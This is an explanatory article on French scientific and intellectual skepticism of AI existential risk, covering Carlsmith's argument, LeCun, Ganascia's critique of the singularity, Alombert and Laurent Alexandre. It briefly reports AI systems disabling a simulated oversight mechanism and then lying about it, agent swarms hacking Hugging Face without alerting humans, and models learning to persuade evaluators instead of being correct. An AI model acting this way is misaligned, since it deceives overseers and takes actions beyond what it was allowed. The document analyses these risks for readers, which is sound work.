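# French scientific and public-intellectual skepticism of AI existential risk

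## What is the dispute about, and who takes part in it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Several researchers who helped to build the field now warn of it in public. Many French-speaking scientists, engineers and essayists respond that such a catastrophe is impossible, that it is far in the future, or that the subject is a distraction. Here, *skeptic* means someone who holds that existential risk from AI is impossible, remote or not worth acting on now. A skeptic may still worry a great deal about other harms from AI, such as fraud, surveillance or lost jobs.

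The dispute divides even the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for the neural-network methods behind today's systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are deeply worried about AI wiping out humanity. Yann LeCun, who is French, told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all".

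### The argument for existential risk

The argument for existential risk has four basic steps: AI may surpass humans, its goals may differ from ours, it may resist correction, and the result could be irreversible. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set this out as six premises about what will happen by 2070, and even philosophers who reject the argument tend to start from that version.

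On this view, humans dominate the planet largely because they plan, learn and communicate better than other animals, and machines need not share the brain's limits. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times. This comparison shows only that the brain is not a natural ceiling, because clock speed is not the same as intelligence. Carlsmith worries about systems with three properties. They would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power over people would get them. That is a lower bar than *superintelligence*, which means far outperforming humans in almost every intellectual task.

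Popular versions of the story often add *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. They may also add the *technological singularity*, the supposed point at which this happens so fast that nobody can foresee the human future any longer. Carlsmith puts little weight on either idea. French critics have focused much of their criticism on the singularity, but refuting it would not refute most of his premises.

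A machine's goals may differ from its makers' because no engineer writes them out line by line. A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and the models of the French company Mistral, first learns to predict text, and its developers then adjust it by rewarding the outputs they want. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It can fail because the reward is a poor stand-in for the real aim. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but didn't make the systems correct more often. Alignment can also fail because the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when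 they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds such cases less alarming than they look. He argues that simple agents misread simple goals, but that a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is far less likely to. He tried OpenAI's GPT-4o on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours to speed up the trials. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. But Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. The instruction was leading, so the tests are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they do suggest that a model's good answers about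 ethics are a poor guide to what it will do when given a task.

A machine with slightly wrong goals would be little more than a nuisance if people could always correct it. The argument that they might not be able to relies on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all benefit from surviving and acquiring resources. For example, neither a system that runs a warehouse nor one that proves theorems can finish its job if someone switches it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but has no goals, whereas a capable agent with the wrong objectives might work against the people trying to contain it.

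Thorstad's main objection is to this point. He argues that an agent will not necessarily seek power just because power would help it, and that seeking some power is far from seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He thinks the formal theorems meant to close the gap between power being useful and agents seeking it fail to do so. Probably the hardest question in the dispute is whether artificial agents will have similar competing concerns and keep to them under pressure.

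In the last step, an accident becomes an existential catastrophe because nobody can undo it. Even if humanity survived, permanently losing power over its own future would count as such a catastrophe. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but researchers set different thresholds for it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold, requiring only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

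People can agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control, depending on which bar they use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) counts this among several such episodes. The episode looks like a loss of control by the lower bar but not by the higher one, since people got control back.

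There is also a passive form, in which people gradually hand over decisions to machines, out of trust or competitive pressure, until they have in effect given up control. This form requires no hostile agent. Carlsmith's argument and most of what follows concern the active form.

Because each of his premises assumes the ones before it, their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone gives each of the six a 60 percent chance:

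0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.047

That comes to a little under 5 percent. The 60 percent is only an illustration. Carlsmith's own total was about 5 percent in 2021, but he called it highly unstable and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. The multiplication is more useful than any of these totals because it shows that anyone who gives a single premise a 1 percent chance cannot put this route to catastrophe above 1 percent, whatever probabilities they give the other premises. A skeptic therefore needs only one good objection, and skeptics differ a good deal over which premise to reject.

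### Four skeptical claims

Four skeptical claims are often confused with one another: that superhuman AI is impossible, that it is far off, that it would be controllable, and that talking about it does harm. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems have the capabilities for it, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The first two claims are that systems will never have these capabilities, or won't have them soon. The third concerns propensity and opportunity. The fourth concerns none of the three conditions and could be true even if the danger is real.

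A philosopher who thinks that no machine could ever match human judgment believes that superhuman AI will never arrive, rather than that it is far off. She therefore needs no theory of how to control it, and may regard extinction stories as harmless entertainment. But people who seem to hold this view often hold a weaker one. At a conference at the École polytechnique, the American statistician Michael Jordan said that AI "won't break the secret of human intelligence for now", as HEC Paris reported. The words "for now" put him in a different camp from the philosopher, because they leave open the possibility that AI will do so later.

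Someone can hold the second claim, that superhuman AI is far off, without holding the others, for example by expecting it in sixty years and dreading its arrival. Carlsmith says his main arguments do not depend on a date. LeCun's reason for thinking it distant is technical. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying at VivaTech, a Paris trade fair, that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through LLMs. Of the four claims, this one is the most exposed to new evidence. In February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents still failed reliably on longer tasks, but that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

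An engineer might expect superhuman systems within five years, trust her monitoring to catch any trouble, and welcome public anxiety because it protects her testing budget. She would hold only the third claim. LeCun holds the second, third and fourth. In Paris in June 2023, he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but that they would still run in a data centre with an off switch (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He therefore rejects the first claim, though careless summaries of French skepticism sometimes attribute it to him. He also thinks that people confuse intelligence with dominance, according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, which cites one of his posts. Even if an off switch would stop a rebellious machine, it does little about the passive form of lost control, in which nobody wants to press it.

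A government official could privately fear extinction and still think the warnings do harm because public alarm leads to worse decisions. LeCun calls the warnings of AI executives "incredibly destructive", partly because they terrify the public. Another version of the claim that the warnings do harm concerns *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's leading firms shape rules to their own advantage. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports the charge, common among American investors, that those who warn of catastrophe are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* attributes a similar view to LeCun, in which panic is followed by a request to legislators, and the resulting laws smother small firms and open-source software. This may be a fair account of the warnings' effects, but it doesn't show that the warnings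 are false, since a company can profit from a true warning.

### The people

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia calls the Singularity a myth in the title of his book, *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). Luc Julia, an engineer, disputes that "intelligence" is the right word for AI systems. Laurent Alexandre, a physician turned entrepreneur and essayist, is on the other side. He brought *transhumanism*, the movement that wants technology to extend human life and abilities beyond their biological limits, to a wide French audience, and scientists objected to his warnings about AI. Critics from philosophy and the social sciences mostly ask whose interests talk of extinction serves and which present harms it hides.

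LeCun is by far the best known of the skeptics, but the label "French" fits him only partly. He has long worked in the United States, as a professor at New York University and for twelve years at Facebook's parent company, Meta. He was running Facebook's AI laboratory when Collège de France's *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016) announced him as a visiting professor in Paris. His new company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris, has an office in New York, and builds systems that he expects to replace LLMs. He therefore competes with the firms whose warnings he dismisses, which is relevant when he or anyone else brings up commercial motives.

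Bengio, who made his career at a French-speaking university in Montréal, takes the opposite view from LeCun's, which is evidence against the idea that the French language breeds skepticism. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The report covers the risks of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One of its two lead writers, Carina Prunkl, works at Inria, the French national institute for computer science.

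France has advocates of *AI safety research*, which aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI and includes work on alignment and the testing of dangerous capabilities. It also has campaigners, including Maxime Fournes, president of the group Pause IA. The commentary site Obsant (2026) reports with approval that Fournes speaks of an existential threat and wants a pause until people have agreed on rules.

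American guides to the debate usually sort people by what they want done about AI. *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by Business Standard, describes one camp that would slow AI down, one that would speed it up and one in between. TPR adds the effective accelerationists, who want faster development and expect great benefits from it. These categories fit the French debate badly, because a person can consider extinction a fantasy and still want strict rules for AI on other grounds. LeCun also criticizes *effective altruism* (EA), which he calls "super toxic". The movement began in Oxford, seeks the most good per unit of effort and has funded much work on existential risk.

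### Timeline, 2017 to autumn 2026

- **2017:** Ganascia publishes *Le mythe de la Singularité*.
- **March 2023:** Some 1,100 technologists and researchers, by Taylor's count, call for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI.
- **June 2023:** LeCun tells a press event in Paris that the idea of a grave threat to humanity is "preposterously ridiculous".
- **February 2025:** Paris hosts the international AI summit, after Bletchley Park and Seoul.
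- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face.
- **September 2026:** The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown.
- **1 October 2026:** Forlini publishes the interview in which LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents.

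## Why do French critics call the technological singularity a myth?

Ganascia and several other French-speaking critics call the technological singularity a myth because they think its believers have made a science fiction story look like a scientific law. This objection is much stronger against some versions of the idea than others.

### From Good to Kurzweil

The mathematician John von Neumann was among the first to discuss the idea of a technological singularity. According to *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025), he described a moment when technical progress would become too fast and too complex for people to understand. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued for the idea by imagining an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine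 could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The South China Morning Post quotes his conclusion that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought someone would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and science-fiction writer, took up the idea in 1993, calling it the singularity. *Silicon Valley* (2010), an account in French, lists several ways he thought it could happen: computers that become smarter than people, a computer network that "wakes up", and humans who wire themselves to machines or alter the biology of their brains. Vinge expected the event in 2023, though Leroux and Larivée add that he would be surprised only if it had not happened by 2030.

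Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later became a director of engineering at Google, popularized the idea with his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. He has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human can do. He expects that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billion times by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) attributes to him the claim that a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress, proves that the singularity is inevitable. Good's argument contains no such law. Most of the French criticism is aimed at Kurzweil, and it is most effective against his claims.

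### What Ganascia rejects

Ganascia, a professor at Sorbonne University, asked in the subtitle of his 2017 book on the myth of the singularity whether people should fear AI. In the UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he answered that machines "pose no existential threat to humanity". He also chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, at the time.

Ganascia calls the singularity a myth without claiming that machine intelligence is impossible. The researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 conjectured that every mental faculty, including scientific discovery, could be described so precisely that a computer could reproduce it. Ganascia thinks that sixty years of work have neither refuted this conjecture nor proved it beyond doubt. But he rejects the idea of an artificial being that has an intelligence of its own and competes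 with humans. He traces this idea to old legends such as the golem, the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore, and says that Kurzweil, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking revived it. For now, he writes, it owes more to science fiction than to scientific observation.

Ganascia also points to the field's record of bad forecasts. In 1958 the economist Herbert Simon said that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 a ten-year-old child beat a computer at chess, and AI went through about a decade of bad press. A computer did beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon's deadline. His example gives good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045, but little reason to think that what Kurzweil forecasts will never happen.

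### What 32,768 times more computing power would buy

Believers in the singularity often begin with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thirty years contain fifteen such doublings:

2¹⁵ = 32,768

If speed rose in proportion to the transistor count, a calculation that now takes three years and nine months would take about an hour. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, however, since doubling every 18 months for thirty years would multiply the count by 2²⁰, or roughly a million.

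Neither figure measures intelligence. If a chess program checks every possible line of play and each position offers 30 legal moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 30, and looking three moves further multiplies it by 27,000 (30 × 30 × 30). A computer 32,768 times as powerful could therefore search about three moves further ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately. It would play better chess, perhaps much better, but not 32,768 times better. Brute force is hopeless in the board game Go, which has more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible configurations according to Leroux and Larivée. Google's program AlphaGo beat leading human players with the help of neural networks that had learned from data.

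This part of the critics' case is sound. Predicting a date for superintelligence from a chart of transistor counts requires an assumption about how much intelligence a given amount of computing power produces, and the chart doesn't contain that information. Computing power does matter, though. Ganascia himself attributes the revival of AI since 2010 to machines powerful enough to run deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, on enormous quantities of data. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much ability a given amount of computing produces, and the answer has changed as the methods have changed.

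The trend may also stop. Leroux and Larivée, who build on Ganascia's book, note that engineers cannot shrink components forever. The analyst Theodore Modis makes a more general objection: natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve, which levels off. He adds that by the time an observer can see the curve bending, only about a tenfold increase is left. A little algebra shows where such a figure comes from. If E is the value on the pure exponential and K is the ceiling, the standard S-curve has the value

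N = E / (1 + E/K)

When the exponential E reaches a tenth of the limit K, the actual quantity N is E/1.1, only about 9 percent below E. Up to that point, a plot of the data would look almost perfectly exponential. But N is already K/11, so it can grow only by another factor of 11.

Modis's point is a good warning against extrapolation, but the ceiling applies to one technology, and engineers can switch to another. In 2022 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia declared Moore's law dead while presenting new graphics chips, and days later the head of Intel insisted that it was alive. Leroux and Larivée tell this story to show that companies read the data however it suits their products. Nvidia could declare the law dead without undermining its own products because its chips do many calculations in parallel, which is another way to get more computing when components stop shrinking.

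There is a further problem, with the word *singularity* itself. In mathematics it can mean a point where a function shoots off to infinity, and steady doubling never does that. After 60 years of Moore's law the factor would be about a billion, which is huge but finite, and it would still be finite in every later year. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the doublings have to come faster and faster. If the first takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, infinitely many of them fit into four years:

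2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

No physical process could keep that up, but the sum shows the difference. Even if Moore's law never ended, it would not produce a singularity, because something would have to shorten the doubling time. Leroux and Larivée complain that the mathematical term makes science fiction look like science, and they are right when the argument rests on steady exponential growth.

Kurzweil also extends his curve back to the first cells, then runs it through mammals, farming and cities to the personal computer. In *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution* (2017), a review that welcomes Ganascia's book as a cold shower, the neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari objects that this leaves out the mass extinctions. He lists six, from 445 million years ago to 13,000 years ago, and says even a schoolchild can see that they don't fit an exponential. This objection is probably too quick,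 since a stock market can grow exponentially over a century despite several crashes. The choice of milestones is a bigger weakness. Anyone listing great turning points today will think of more from recent times than from ancient ones, so progress will seem to speed up whether or not it did.

### The comparison with religion

Ben-Ari finds Ganascia's parallel with the monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world "striking", and Kurzweil's predictions fit it. He promises immortality and union with a higher intelligence, and he gives a date. Others in France have made the same comparison. Fortune (2024) reported that Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, considers American technology bosses' obsession with AI outsmarting humans "very religious". Mensch competes with those bosses for customers, and he had told the *New York Times* that it wasn't safe to let them set the ground rules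 for AI.

The comparison to religion seems a fair description of Kurzweil's followers, but it is a weak argument that they are wrong, because a belief can resemble a religion and still be true. The philosopher François Kammerer, writing in the French-language journal *Klesis*, fully accepts the resemblance and builds on it. He argues that human technology could one day, without breaking any law of nature, create an entity able to play the role that believers give to God, including in matters of salvation. He does not claim this is probable. A refutation would need to show why such an entity is impossible or unlikely, and pointing out that it resembles God doesn't show that.

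The comparison with religion does justify some distrust of believers' testimony. If a person would believe in the singularity whatever the evidence, because he hopes it will give him eternal life, an outsider should ignore his confidence and judge by the other evidence, without counting his belief against the singularity. The comparison also fits some believers better than others. Good's argument involves no salvation, and a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone gets little comfort from that belief, although religions have predicted apocalypses too.

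Some critics use the word *myth* in a non-religious sense. In an essay for the online journal Ill Will, Gabriel Azaïs rejects the reading of the singularity as a prophecy of the end times and prefers to treat it as an allegory of the present, a kind of Frankenstein story gone askew. Read this way, the singularity is not a forecast, so evidence about chips or algorithms has no bearing on it.

### Arsonist firefighters

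Ganascia calls the technology leaders who warn of catastrophe *pompiers pyromanes*, firefighters who start the fires they are supposed to put out. Leroux and Larivée borrow the phrase and find it odd that these leaders also invest enormous sums in the projects that might cause the catastrophe. They suspect that the leaders want to look respectable whatever happens, and that they rely on the public's weak grasp of science and its deference to famous names.

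The charge fits Musk, who warned of disaster and went on building AI. It fits Hawking badly because he was a physicist with no AI company to promote, though Leroux and Larivée put him first on their list. The arsonist image also creates a difficulty for Ganascia in particular, because it implies that the danger is real. If the singularity is a fairy tale, the companies are selling protection against a danger that doesn't exist, which would be dishonest but not dangerous. If they really are creating a danger, the alarm is justified and the complaint is that the wrong people are raising it. Ganascia could reply that the harm is of another kind, such as investors and governments spending money on fantasies. Leroux and Larivée, crediting his book, give the example of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain on a supercomputer and cost about a billion dollars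 by their figure. More than a hundred researchers protested against its aims and management.

### Besnier and Alombert on the machine as a double

French philosophers were making similar complaints long before Ganascia's book. In *La société de l'information ou la religion de l'insignifiance*, Jean-Michel Besnier (2002) criticized enthusiasm for the internet. The philosopher Hegel had claimed that the mind would finally understand all of reality and find nothing foreign left in it, and Besnier thought that internet enthusiasts now expected the same from the network. He called their enthusiasm a religion of insignificance because its followers care more about making contact than about having anything to say. In his view, they need no god above them because they revere connection itself. One enthusiast looked forward to each human becoming a "neuron of the Earth".

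Besnier blamed this partly on intellectuals. He argued that structuralist philosophers and the founders of cybernetics, the early science of control and communication in animals and machines, had spent decades undermining the idea of a thinking subject, which left their readers ready to dissolve themselves in a network. Ganascia, who also considered the singularity a myth, disputed part of that history. He denied that Derrida, Barthes and Foucault had meant the same thing by "text" and "author" as American hypertext theorists did. Besnier told his audience that he was not convinced.

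Besnier also reported an objection to his own approach. When he had questioned AI specialists about their metaphysical ambitions some years earlier, several replied that they had no idea what he was talking about and were only tinkering with machines to make work and daily life easier. He left open how far such grand talk affects the technology. But some of the people who built today's systems now make such prophecies themselves, so a critic can no longer assume that the engineers privately find them silly.

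In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), an essay for the online review La Vie des idées, the philosopher Anne Alombert begins with terms such as "smart phone", "machine learning" and "conversational agent", which attribute mental powers to devices. She thinks these metaphors serve the digital industry and make people readier to believe in the singularity, and she finds the same mythology in the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

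She relies on two French philosophers of technology and science. Gilbert Simondon criticized the "mythical representation of the robot", in which people treat machines as doubles of themselves, with a soul and a separate existence, and forget that humans design, make and use them. Georges Canguilhem, who had supervised Simondon's thesis, complained in 1980 about terms such as "artificial brain" and "conscious machine". He said that scientists had legitimately used the brain as a model for research, but that advertisers then turned the model into propaganda, which hid the people who make decisions behind the anonymity of a machine.

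Alombert says her criticism does not deny the dangers of AI, but she thinks the singularity leads people to ask about the wrong ones. She would ask what happens to people who let machines write for them, rather than whether machines will think. She draws a comparison with Plato's *Phaedrus*, where an Egyptian king fears that writing will weaken the memory it is supposed to help. Because language models produce likely sequences of words, she expects a culture that relies on them to lose originality, and to lose more as new models train on the output of old ones. Her claim that such systems eliminate *all* novelty goes too far, since a sentence made of likely words can still express a new idea. The milder claim, that they pull writing towards the average, is plausible and testable.

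She has since developed the theme with two co-editors in *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2026). Its twenty contributions come from fields as different as mathematics, translation and the visual arts, and the publisher presents the book as a way past both "transhumanist mythologies" and the false choice between fascination and rejection.

The critique of metaphors is limited because the argument for existential risk does not depend on them. One can worry that a program will carry out a plan its makers did not want without believing that it has a soul, or even that it thinks. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, and this happened regardless of what we call it. Canguilhem's worry still holds, however, because a company that says "the AI did it" hides its own decision to deploy the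 system.

### Good's argument without Moore's law

After quoting Good, the South China Morning Post names Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers among those who have made similar predictions, and then explains the central idea by way of Moore's law. This is a very common way to tell the story, and it mixes up two arguments. Good's has roughly these steps:

1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
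2. That machine will design a better one than people could.
3. The better machine will do the same, and so on.

Good's argument does not depend on transistor counts. Even if chips stopped improving, machines might still find better ways to use the existing ones, so refuting Kurzweil's curves does not refute Good. His argument is awkward for Ganascia, because if it is an open question whether a computer can reproduce every mental faculty, including scientific discovery, then it is also an open question whether a computer can do the work of an AI researcher, which is nearly Good's first step.

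Good's argument is weaker at the end, where he says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because his premises can be true without one. If the first machine scores 100 for design skill and each generation scores 50% higher than the last, the tenth successor scores about 5,767. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gains are 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and keep halving, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever reaches 200.

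This is probably the best reply open to Ganascia, and it is stronger than any argument about religion. People who believe in the singularity have to show that the gains don't shrink, and they can't show this from logic or Moore's law. But the reply is less reassuring than it seems, because a machine that levelled off at twice the ability of the best human designers could still be dangerous if its goals were wrong, even though it would not be a singularity.

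Ganascia also argues that machines remain subject to the objectives people have assigned to them. He grants that they already exceed human abilities "in most fields", but he describes their autonomy as "purely technological", meaning that a chain of causes leads from the information they take in to the decision that comes out. In his view, they have no moral autonomy and no will of their own.

The last clause is the weak one, even if everything before it is true. The agent that kept running to where its coin used to be had no will of its own either, yet it learned a different objective from the one its developers had assigned. Even a machine that keeps strictly to its assigned goal can do harm if someone stated the goal carelessly, as in the story of the AI that gives people tumours to cure cancer faster. Both are examples of the alignment problem. Ganascia could answer that these are product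 faults, that some human is responsible for each of them, and that engineers and regulators know how to deal with faulty products. That answer is reasonable as long as the fault shows up before the product becomes hard to recall, but he gives no reason to expect that it always will.

In the more recent *Mythologies de l'IA*, Ganascia turns to a wider set of fears, including that AI lies, manipulates, discriminates, takes jobs or turns against its makers. He borrows the idea of modern mythologies from Roland Barthes and compares the dangers of AI with those Ulysses meets on his way home. In this comparison, AI holds people captive as the nymph Calypso held Ulysses, and hypnotizes them like the sirens' song. The publisher's description calls AI's misdeeds "presumed", so he has hardly become an alarmist. But the dangers he picks out work by seduction, and people no longer wanting to free themselves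 from AI looks rather like a passive loss of control.

### Is AI already improving itself?

When Ganascia wrote in 2018 that no experiments supported the idea of a rival intelligence, there was little to measure. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so researchers can partly observe Good's loop.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. There is good reason to treat the figure with caution, because Anthropic counted its own work, used its own models to make the ratings, and sells the product that the figure makes look better. People also still supervised the work that Claude led, so Claude was not improving AI on its own.

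Even taken at face value, Claude's share of the work is a weaker indicator of speed than it appears. Suppose, generously, that Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the remaining 74 percent took as long as before. The work as a whole would then go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At a share of 90 percent, the same calculation gives a factor of 10, and at 99 percent, 100. Real research doesn't divide up so neatly, but in general the work that still needs people, or experiments that take a fixed time to run, limits the overall speed until almost none of that work is left.

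Believers in the singularity can point out that the share in Anthropic's figures rose more than twenty-five-fold in six months. Skeptics can answer that a share cannot exceed 100 percent, so this growth has to slow soon, and that a speed-up of a third is far from a self-reinforcing process. Better evidence for Good's claim would be a series of models in which each arrived sooner than the last, or improved on it by more, without a matching increase in staff and chips. Vinge's date of 2023 passed without a singularity. Kurzweil's date of 2029 will be a fairer test than most predictions get, because he specified what the machine should be able to do by then.

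## What did Laurent Alexandre warn of, and why did scientists object?

Predictions like Kurzweil's reached a wide French public largely through Laurent Alexandre, who warned that AI would soon outperform most human brains and that people would have to enhance theirs to compete. Critics objected to his use of IQ and genetics and to the confidence of his forecasts. His main fear also differed from that of AI safety researchers, though the two are easy to confuse.

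Alexandre trained as a surgeon and also has degrees from Sciences Po, the business school HEC, and ENA, which trained France's senior civil servants. According to the biography in Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), he founded the website Doctissimo in the 1990s, sold it in 2008 and then developed DNA Vision, a DNA-sequencing company. He published *La mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death") in 2011 and *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences"), his book on AI, in 2017.

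Alexandre is still a regular guest in debates on the subject. *Temps forts* (2025), the programme guide of the parliamentary television channel LCP, announced a Friday-evening debate on AI between him and the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven. In September 2026, he was one of five participants in a long Atlantico discussion on whether AI might wipe out humanity.

### The war of intelligences

The neuroradiologist Luc Picard (2018) summarizes Alexandre's book *La Guerre des Intelligences* fairly sympathetically in a review of the same title. Alexandre starts from the idea that intelligence, which he calls "the mother of all inequalities", let humans dominate the world. He says machines will now compete with human intelligence, and he expects the minimum IQ that a person needs to stay competitive with AI to rise considerably from the 2030s. He thinks school can't help much because "everything happens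 before birth".

He then imagines a minority, the "Amish of intelligence", refusing enhancement. Humanity splits into one group with a very high IQ and another that is mentally deficient by comparison, so the state has to create a welfare benefit for "cognitive inferiority". Transhumanists and "bioconservatives" replace left and right as the opposing sides in politics.

Alexandre explained how enhancement would work in a 2023 essay for Revue Politique, written to accompany a new version of the book for the age of ChatGPT. He describes a competition between the school for biological brains, which needs thirty years to produce an engineer or a radiologist, and the school for AI, which needs a few hours. To keep up, parents would choose among embryos or modify their genes, and later fit their children with brain electronics. He expects education to become a "branch of medicine" from 2040, and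 says schools in 2050 will have to make every child as intelligent as ChatGPT.

Alexandre's argument is a form of transhumanism based on necessity. Transhumanists usually want enhancement for its own benefits, whereas he says that parents will have no other hope of giving their children a future. He made his name as an author and businessman, not as a representative of France's organised transhumanist movement, the Association française transhumaniste (also known as Technoprog).

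The remedy looks hopeless by his own figures. If parents had selected a brilliant embryo in 2023 and the child took the usual thirty years to become a radiologist, she would start work in 2053. But Alexandre now says that AI will pass almost all humans in 2027, 26 years earlier, and it would presumably keep improving in the meantime. Implants for adults would be quicker, and he quotes Elon Musk, who owns the implant company Neuralink, on the need for them. But nobody has yet shown that an implant can make a healthy person more intelligent. The "few hours" given for training AI are also misleading. That might be enough time to train a small program that reads one kind of scan, but training a frontier model takes much longer.

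In the 2017 book, Alexandre also warned that France was underdeveloped in AI and that most of the 350 French start-ups claiming to work on it were really doing ordinary computing. He wrote that Americans turn a new technology into a business, the Chinese copy it and the Europeans regulate it. He expected the makers of medical software, all of them American or Chinese, to take over doctors' power, including the power to make ethical decisions.

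Alexandre's warning is very different from the alignment problem because it would still apply if an AI always did exactly what its owner wanted. Such a machine could still make a worker's skills worthless and belong to a company in California. Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, needs machines that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Alexandre also wants to change people, whereas AI safety researchers try to change the machine or keep control of it.

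### IQ and genes

Picard's main reservation is about the evidence on intelligence. He remarks that Alexandre knows IQ is a rather mediocre measure but still rests much of the argument on it. He also thinks the book's own facts qualify its claims about genes. Alexandre reports that the average French IQ fell by four points between 1990 and 2009, that regular cannabis use lowers IQ by eight points, and that building latrines would raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling, because it prevents infections that damage children's brains. If these figures are right, they count against the idea that everything happens before birth. A nation's genes hardly change in nineteen years, so the environment would have to explain most of the fall.

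There is a deeper problem with the percentages. In the 2023 essay Alexandre writes that DNA determines more than 50 percent of our intelligence, and that 64 percent of our differences in reading ability are genetic. He cites the work of the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin at King's College London. The second claim is about differences between people, and the first turns the same kind of statistic into a claim about intelligence itself. Geneticists define heritability as a ratio:

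heritability = variation due to genes / total variation

Suppose that genes account for 64 units of the variation in reading scores and everything else accounts for 36. The heritability is 64 / (64 + 36), or 64 percent. If the government then improves the worst schools enough to halve the non-genetic variation, the heritability rises to 64 / (64 + 18), or 78 percent. Children need someone to teach them to read however high the heritability is, and in this example schools would be doing more for the weakest readers than before. Yet someone who interprets heritability as Alexandre does would conclude that schools mattered less.

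His evidence about schools has a similar gap. France halved the size of first-year primary classes in its poorest areas, and Alexandre reports that this raised results by only 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics. On a scale like IQ's, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these small gains would be about 1.2 and 2 points. But the comparison pupils were also at school, in bigger classes, so the comparison measures the effect of class size and can't show that school itself achieves little.

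Alexandre answers objections to IQ by saying that nobody can manage what they refuse to measure. A doctor would not monitor lung cancer without a scanner, he writes, or diabetes without testing blood sugar. This reasonably defends measuring cognitive ability in general. He then says that the taboo on IQ expresses the elite's unconscious wish to keep its monopoly on intelligence, but critics' hidden motives have no bearing on whether the statistics support Alexandre's conclusions. He is not a fatalist, since he wants society to break genetic determinism by 2050 and to make a high IQ a right for everyone. He also opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would sideline people whom AI has overtaken.

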